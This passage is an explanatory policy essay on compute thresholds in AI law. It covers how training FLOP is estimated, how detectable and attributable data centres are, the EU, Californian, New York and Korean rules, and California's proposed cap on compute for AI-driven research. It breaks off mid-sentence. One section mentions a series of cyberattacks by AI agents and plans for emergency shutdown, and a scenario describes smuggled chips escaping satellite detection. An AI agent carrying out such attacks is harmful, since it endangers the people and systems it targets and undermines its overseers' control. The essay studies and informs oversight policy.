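# Compute Thresholds in AI Law and the Case for Regulating Computing Power That Can Be Detected and Attributed

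## What training compute is, and what makes it detectable and attributable

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers track it because it accounts for much of a large model's cost, and researchers use it to compare models. In recent years, the European Union and several US states have placed extra legal duties on companies whose models are trained with more than a fixed number of operations.

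The number of operations in a training run can't be observed directly, but the machines that perform them fill buildings, use electricity, give off heat and have a buyer. How well a government can use these traces to identify a particular training run and the people behind it depends a good deal on the size of the run and whose chips it uses.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

These models consist of billions of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets the values of the parameters. The computer takes a stretch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and has the model predict what comes next. It then measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A full training run covers trillions of tokens.

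Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to render images. NVIDIA sells the best-known ones. A single NVIDIA H100, which many developers have used for training, would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations at a realistic pace. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one machine. The chips exchange results constantly and sit idle when the links are slow, so developers usually keep a cluster in one data centre.

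Inference means running a model after it has been trained, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. One answer takes very little compute, and a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but the total across all answers is large. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud business. The same chips can do both training and inference, and a building full of them looks the same from the street whichever they are doing.

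### An amount and a speed

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to confuse because manufacturers write "FLOPS" for a speed and lawyers often write "FLOPs" for an amount.

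Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An NVIDIA A100, an older chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A thousand A100s running at full speed without a pause would need just over a year to reach 10^25 operations.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Someone who knows the design of a model can use the parameter-based estimate:

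training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares this with a detailed count that includes the extra work of handling long texts. That count is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

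"Mixture-of-experts" models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these active parameters count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token has the same training compute as a 50-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

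Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Halving the number of bits per value, from 16 to 8, typically doubles the peak speed. We can check the method against Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a large run.

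Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates mostly agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. Heim and Koessler argue that the details of measurement hardly matter while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They are probably right when the goal is to identify the largest models. But a factor of two matters to a company whose estimate is 8 × 10^24 when the limit is 10^25, because the other estimate could put it over the limit.

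The two methods also require a company to disclose different things. A company can make the parameter-based estimate before training starts, but checking it requires details of the model and its data that companies guard closely. A cloud provider can roughly check the hardware-based estimate from its own records. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method to regulators partly for that reason. However, it cannot distinguish between training techniques used on the same chips, and it misses work done on machines outside the developer's control. The European Commission accepts either method, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes. Neither method determines which operations to count toward a model's total, such as whether to include those that generated its artificial training data.

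### From operations to megawatts

The hardware-based formula can also be used to estimate how many chips a training run needs. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, and frontier training runs generally don't use it. The usable peak is half that, about 989 trillion. At 40% utilisation over 90 days (7.78 million seconds), one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a training run of 10^25 operations would need roughly 3,250 chips.

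A site's power demand can be estimated from the number of chips it holds. According to NVIDIA, a server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment and then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. The whole site therefore needs 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for NVIDIA's current Rubin chip, which has a 16-bit peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of these chips, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts each.

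| Operations in 90 days | H100 chips | Power of the H100 site | Cooling an outsider might see at the H100 site | Rubin chips | Power of the Rubin site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.6–0.7 MW | Units like those on ordinary commercial buildings | 80 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 5.7–6.6 MW | Chillers like a hospital's, perhaps a few cooling towers | 800 | 2 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 57–66 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 8,000 | 20 MW |

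Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and removing that heat makes large sites detectable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts. It relies on one image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed four below it, at 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This is thin evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites, but the reasoning behind it is solid. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size, whereas a 1-megawatt site uses the same cooling equipment as a supermarket or a hotel.

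A 90-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s is therefore well above the line, and one of 10^25 is somewhat below it. Spreading the 10^25 operations over a year shrinks the site further, to about 800 H100s and 1.5 megawatts.

Newer chips shrink it more. The Rubin columns use 16-bit arithmetic to keep the comparison fair, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA gives Rubin a peak of 17,500 trillion operations per second. If developers can keep utilisation at 40%, about 1,840 Rubin chips would complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. They would use 4.6 megawatts and fill 26 racks, each the size of a large refrigerator. H100s in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 30 megawatts. NVIDIA first shipped Rubin racks to paying customers in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. In *엔비디아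 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, 박 (2026) reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24 that by 1 December NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month and planned to sell a data centre in a container with seven of them. If each rack holds the standard 72 chips, one container could perform 10^25 operations in about 33 days.

So larger runs are still easier to detect, but a run of any fixed number of operations gets harder to detect with each generation of chips. Buying the hardware leaves a longer-lasting trace than the heat it gives off. At the $5 million to $7.8 million per rack that Tom's Hardware cites, those 26 racks would cost $130 million to $200 million, and few companies sell them.

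### Detectability, attribution and concentration

Detectability is how readily an outside party can find out that computing power exists or is being used in a given way. People often call large data centres "visible" without distinguishing between the two. Existence is easier to detect than use. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside. Identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which would somewhat reduce the customers' privacy.

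Attribution means tying computing power, or a training run, to an identifiable party whom a regulator can hold responsible. Compute is concentrated when a few owners hold large numbers of chips at a few sites, regardless of what anyone knows about those chips. Ownership can be concentrated without location, or location without ownership, since one firm may spread its chips over many small sites and a data centre hall may hold the machines of many firms.

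Researchers can know who owns many AI chips without knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them when it had identified facilities holding only 15%. The mapping project looked only for large sites and has grown since. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

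Four cases pull the properties apart.

| Case | Can outsiders detect it? | Can they attribute it? | Is it concentrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own data centre | Yes, if large | Usually | Yes |
| Rented cloud capacity | The building, but not the customer's run | With the provider's records | Yes |
| A smuggled cluster | With difficulty, if small | With difficulty | Yes |
| Volunteers' computers joined over the internet | The project perhaps, the machines hardly | The organiser perhaps | No |

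A company that trains on its own site leaves the fullest record. Satellite images show cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. In the United States, the generators normally require an air quality permit, which can name the facility's owner and list how many generators there are and their capacity. But Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of its chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI.

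A data centre that a developer rents is as easy to find as one it owns, but the permit doesn't name the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the terms for any one site are often secret. The cloud company may itself be a tenant, and Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, observes that data centre landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Still, some company in the chain bills the developer, and the bill records how much capacity the developer used and for how long. Whether a government can attribute the training run therefore depends on what it is allowed to ask the provider and whether the provider has verified its customer's identity.

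Smuggling makes sales records less useful for tracing who controls the chips. Suppose a front company buys 3,000 H100s, moves them past export controls and runs them in a plain warehouse. The cluster would be as concentrated as a legitimate one, but it would draw only 5 to 6 megawatts, so a satellite search might miss it. The manufacturer's sales records would lead to the front company. Investigators might learn that the chips had gone missing without finding the warehouse, or find the warehouse without knowing whose it was.

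When a model is trained on volunteers' computers, no single machine draws enough power to stand out, and no owner contributes enough to be worth pursuing. But a project that needs thousands of strangers has to recruit them, so its existence and its organiser's name may be public from the first day. The organiser would own almost none of the compute, so it is unclear whom a law should hold responsible. Sastry and colleagues conceded in 2024 that decentralised training, if it became practical, could make compute harder to detect, and detectability is part of their case for governing it.

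### What a rule can count

A lawmaker can regulate compute by measuring the operations used on a model, the capacity of a cluster, or the number of chips someone owns. Koopmanschap and Barten found all three measures in proposals for international AI agreements. The proposals include bans on training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and caps on cluster speed of 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s. One of them, a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Under the table's assumptions, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 operations.

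A count of operations applies to a model regardless of where, or on what machines, the developer trained it. It is also the hardest of the three to check from outside, because once the run ends, only the records of the developer and perhaps a cloud provider show the total. Capacity is a property of equipment that an inspector can visit, and it exists before any training begins. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters in a single data centre with a speed above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, but the owner would have had to report it even if it was used to answer chatbot questions instead of to train a model.

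Chips are easiest to track from the factory, and a registry could begin there because TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips. But a regulator who knows only who owns the chips can infer little about whether they work together or what they do. The number of chips also soon becomes an outdated measure of computing power, since one Rubin can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as four H100s and nearly as much 8-bit arithmetic as nine.

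Regulators can use a count of chips to check a count of operations. A company that had 1,000 H100s for 90 days cannot have performed 10^26 operations on them, even at full utilisation, though it could have rented more chips elsewhere.

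## The compute thresholds in AI laws and bills

Lawmakers who regulate AI by its computing power mostly count operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and South Korea set theirs at 10^26. The consequences of crossing the threshold also differ. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model should be exempt from the strictest duties, while in California the extent of a developer's duties depends on its revenue.

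| Regime | Compute trigger | Second condition | Main duties | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None, but the developer can contest the result | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
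| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; separate limit for clusters | None | Report training, security measures and test results to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on each model, report critical incidents | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
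| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Legislature | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations | Leading-edge technology and a broad, serious impact on people | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

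Illinois's SB 315 also combines 10^26 operations with a revenue condition.

### A presumption in the European Union

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

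A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that developers allocate chips before a large training run starts, and say they should estimate the total compute at that stage. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before training the model. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must still monitor its compute use during and after training.

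The developer can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit actual or forecast test results to show that the model will be well behind the best models. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because in its view such a model still poses risks that someone has to keep managing. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

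The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The 10^25 threshold therefore determines who has to act first, the developer above it or the Commission below it, but not which models the EU regulates most strictly.

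A second number, 10^23 operations, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It appears only in the guidelines, which don't bind developers, and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. It is only an indication, so a model can exceed it without being general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech, which isn't general-purpose if it can do little else.

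### Fixed lines in the United States and South Korea

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected the models and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

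The order's cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second applied only to machines joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. All these figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished setting them.

By then California had tried to put the 10^26 threshold into a statute. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that passed that threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, gives the old bill's limit as 10^26 operations "per second", apparently confusing total operations with a speed that no cluster comes near.

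Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and most of its duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to exceed that amount, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose corporate group had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer".

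Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

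A company above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing those risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. It must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months by default. A company with $100 billion in revenue that has trained no model using more than 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties.

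SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's procedures for contesting a model's classification or designating a model below the threshold. Its coverage of a model depends only on whether training used more than 10^26 operations, even if a model above that line is weak or one below it is dangerous. The legislature's findings in the act state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold, and the committee's analysis lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made in response to opponents.

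When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill's second condition was that a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. Sharing one definition across two large states makes it easier for companies to follow, but a dangerous model that falls outside the definition will be covered by neither law.

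South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26. To fall under the safety duties, a system must also use leading-edge technology and be capable of broadly and seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. A Korean developer can therefore pass 10^26 and still fall outside those duties. This resembles the EU's rebuttable presumption, except that the Korean conditions are part of the definition itself.

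### Which operations count

A model's total training compute depends on where training is considered to begin and end. The EU's count is "cumulative", and the Commission's guidelines generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but list some exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count toward the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
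| Generating artificial training data that the developer keeps private, including samples it discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
| Training the stronger model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | No |
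| Training a separate model to score answers during training | No |

The rule on discarded samples can greatly increase the compute a developer has to count. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, each token kept in this example takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and about six to train on.

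For a model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens kept, generation takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training takes 6 × 10^23. Counting only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the total, an amount equal to a fifth of the EU's threshold.

SB 53's compute total covers the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. The total presumably includes the compute used to generate those answers, since the model can't learn without them. The statute doesn't mention artificial data generated for the original run, so a developer could reasonably arrive at a lower total under California's law than under the EU's for the same model.

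The two texts also treat number formats slightly differently. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", so training with integers doesn't lower a developer's total. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Under the guidelines, these count the same at any precision, so switching to faster 8-bit floating-point arithmetic doesn't lower the total either.

The exception for experiments may soon become hard to apply. It covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training technique. AI agents now do a growing share of that research. If an agent runs the experiments, draws the lesson and changes the training code, the compute no longer fits the exception's wording and would seem to count toward the total under the general rule. The Commission wrote the list in July 2025 and expects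 to change it as the technology develops.

The guidelines also let a developer use any estimation method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true total could be above the threshold. This margin is generous, but a tighter one would be hard to justify when the two standard estimation methods can differ by a factor of two.

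### Where the numbers came from

Lawmakers settled on the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in late 2023, when the obvious benchmark was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was just low enough to include it. The American threshold of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's total, so it would first apply to a later generation of models. Models are not known to become dangerous at either threshold.

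The largest training runs then kept growing. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler described, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would correspond to one of about 3 × 10^26 in 2025. The legislature kept the same threshold, which had once exceeded the compute used for any known model. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the leading developers could reach it with their current generation of models.

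The Commission documented its choice of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models in more detail. A recital to the AI Act, an explanatory passage without binding force, mentions models with at least a billion parameters. To convert this parameter count into operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and the Commission took 10^23 as typical.

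The smallest of the eight models had used more compute than the largest, because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the largest. This is a good argument for counting operations rather than parameters. But the Commission's threshold depended heavily on which models it looked at. It had proposed a lower figure in its public consultation, then raised it after deciding that several of its examples, from universities and non-profit groups, weren't representative of the models the law was meant for.

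Erben and colleagues argue for using compute, even though the numbers are rough, because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test and outsiders can potentially check the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies with money. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tying it to a fixed level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

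That choice determines which way the threshold should move. A threshold meant to cover the leading models should rise as the largest runs grow, but one meant to cover every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art" and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the better reading is probably that the threshold should rise.

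### Changing the numbers

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. Amendments in September 2025 removed this power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

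In place of the power, California adopted an annual report in which the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first is due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the department should look for simple definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and it should align them with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. These criteria favour counts of operations over tests of capability, because nobody can run those tests until a model exists.

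The report's recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a bill. A California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, about a year after the first report is due. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will by then use about four times as much compute as when the department made its recommendation.

The EU can change its threshold more quickly, because the Commission can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission has been slow to use this power. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note.

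Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July and left the 10^25 threshold in place. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems but didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

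An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than it would in California, because developers can contest the EU's presumption. But to do so, each developer whose model is now ordinary has to assemble evidence, and the Commission has to assess it, give reasons for its decision and, if it intends to refuse, hear the developer first. The longer the threshold goes unchanged, the more of these cases there could be, and they would occupy the same officials who are supposed to supervise the most advanced models.

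Legislators may still have good reasons to set the threshold themselves. An official with the power to change it could lower it to bring new companies under the law, or raise it to exempt a favoured one. A developer planning a months-long training run also needs to know which rules will apply when it ends. SB 53's drafters chose certainty over speed in updating the threshold, a choice that would be easier to defend if the largest training runs grew more slowly.

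### Proposals for a federal rule

No federal statute sets a compute threshold yet. An executive order by President Trump leaves an official to define which models it covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress at the start of December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

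The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The choice of threshold matters more when the duty is this heavy. If California's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish an unnecessary report, but under an approval rule the same mistake would delay the model's release. A legislature that wants stronger duties therefore has more reason to let developers contest the classification, as the EU did.

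Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, published its own proposal in June, addressed mainly to the federal government. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

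Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic doesn't specify which stages of training count toward the total. It adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

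Anthropic's critics suspect that large companies favour such rules because they hold back smaller rivals. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made this accusation on X in October 2025, calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was writing about state laws, eight months before this proposal, but his objection can be tested against the proposal's wording. The table applies SB 53 and Anthropic's criteria to four imaginary companies.

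| Largest model | Annual revenue, all from AI | Annual AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 operations | $50 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | $600 million | $800 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $50 million | $400 million | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | None | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |

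The objection fails against the current text because a developer has to meet a financial test as well as the compute threshold, so a small company would be exempt however much compute it used. The proposal is more lenient on this point than SB 53, which places some duties on every developer above 10^26 and which the committee recorded Anthropic as supporting. The additional companies that Anthropic's proposal would cover are medium-sized developers with large AI revenues, and start-ups with little or no revenue but more than $1 billion a year to spend on research. Such start-ups aren't small in any way that matters for the cost of compliance.

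Sacks's argument would be stronger if it were about how the criteria might be amended later. The agency could revise them every year, and Anthropic doesn't commit to keeping the financial test if a capability threshold is introduced. A threshold based on capabilities alone could cover a company with 20 employees and one very good model. There is real disagreement about whether it should, since such a model could be as dangerous as a large company's.

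The state laws Sacks was attacking also do not apply to most start-ups. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Newer chips will lower this cost, and the lighter duties in SB 53 will gradually apply to smaller companies unless the legislature raises the threshold.

### A cap on compute for automated research

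In November 2026 California's government proposed limiting something different, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The proposal is part of an 85-page plan produced after Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on AI safety following a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises a "power to cap" recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Newsom presented the plan as a template for federal regulation.

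Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin adds that companies would report every quarter how they divide up their computing power, including the share that goes to AIs that do AI research. California could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

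A training threshold applies to one model and adds up operations over its whole development. The cap would apply to a company and limit a share of its computing power in a given period:

share = compute used by AIs doing AI research ÷ the company's total compute

Much of the compute in the top line would be inference, because an AI agent that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments is a trained model in use. A company could exceed the cap without using anywhere near 10^26 operations to train a model. It could also train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and stay within the cap, if people did enough of the research.

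Because the limit is a fraction, larger companies would get larger allowances. Under a 20% cap, a company with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 for automated research, while one with 50,000 could use 10,000. A company could also increase its allowance by buying chips to serve more customers. If the danger comes from the absolute speed of automated research, it would be more direct to limit the amount of computing power used for that research. However, the state wouldn't need to revise a fraction each time companies build new data centres.

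Deciding what belongs in the top line is harder. Wiblin, who supports the plan and considers the cap its most important part, warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the definition by relabelling their work. An agent that fixes a bug in a company's training software may be doing AI research or routine maintenance, and the chips and the building look the same either way. Regulators would have to rely on the company's logs and on independent evaluators, whom the plan would give full access to the people and information they need.

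None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to follow through on the plan. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named its proposals on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and emergency shutdown, but not the cap.

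## The case for regulating concentrated, attributable compute

Sastry and colleagues point out that authorities can't penalize a firm for skipping safety measures required by law until they learn of the violation. Supporters of regulating concentrated compute therefore want agencies to watch the few places that hold enough chips to train a frontier model, where records already connect the chips to a company. They would leave small amounts of compute alone because policing them would be expensive and would intrude on people who pose little risk.

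### Four properties of compute

A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to build an AI model. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, rated these inputs and the finished model on four properties that would help a regulator. The table compares compute with data, talent and the finished model.

| | Compute | Data | Talent | Trained model |
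|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that need power, cooling and permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Algorithms are harder to detect because they can be stored on a memory stick.

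Chips are excludable, which means that whoever holds them can stop other people from using them. Anyone who wants to train a model must own or rent chips, and an owner can cut off a customer by disconnecting the machines. A chip that is busy with one job also can't do another. Published algorithms have neither property. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Because chips are excludable, a regulator can order a supplier to stop selling them or a cloud company to close an account, a sanction that can work faster than a fine.

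Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A company's talent is much harder to measure, and a government that tried to ration researchers would soon violate their civil liberties. But the compute that went into a particular model is harder to establish than the capacity of a cluster.

A handful of companies dominate several steps of the chip supply chain. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and developing those machines took decades and billions of dollars. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. Sastry and colleagues also put NVIDIA's share of data centre GPUs above 90%, but chip design has since become less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, match the combined peak speed of almost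 4 million NVIDIA H100s. That is about a fifth of the world's AI compute. China is also building a supply chain around Huawei's chips, where American rules have much less force.

These properties make compute convenient to regulate, but they don't establish a need to regulate it. Most product regulation deals with how people use a product or with the harm it does. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why that wouldn't be enough for the most capable models. First, each copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so a government would struggle to find every copy once someone had published or stolen the model. Second, even a single user could cause widespread harm, for instance by getting the model to design a pathogen and sharing the design. If they are right, the best time to intervene is before release, while the model is still in the developer's cluster.

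### Ten large sites or ten thousand small ones

In the standard economic model of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company that cares only about money compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with

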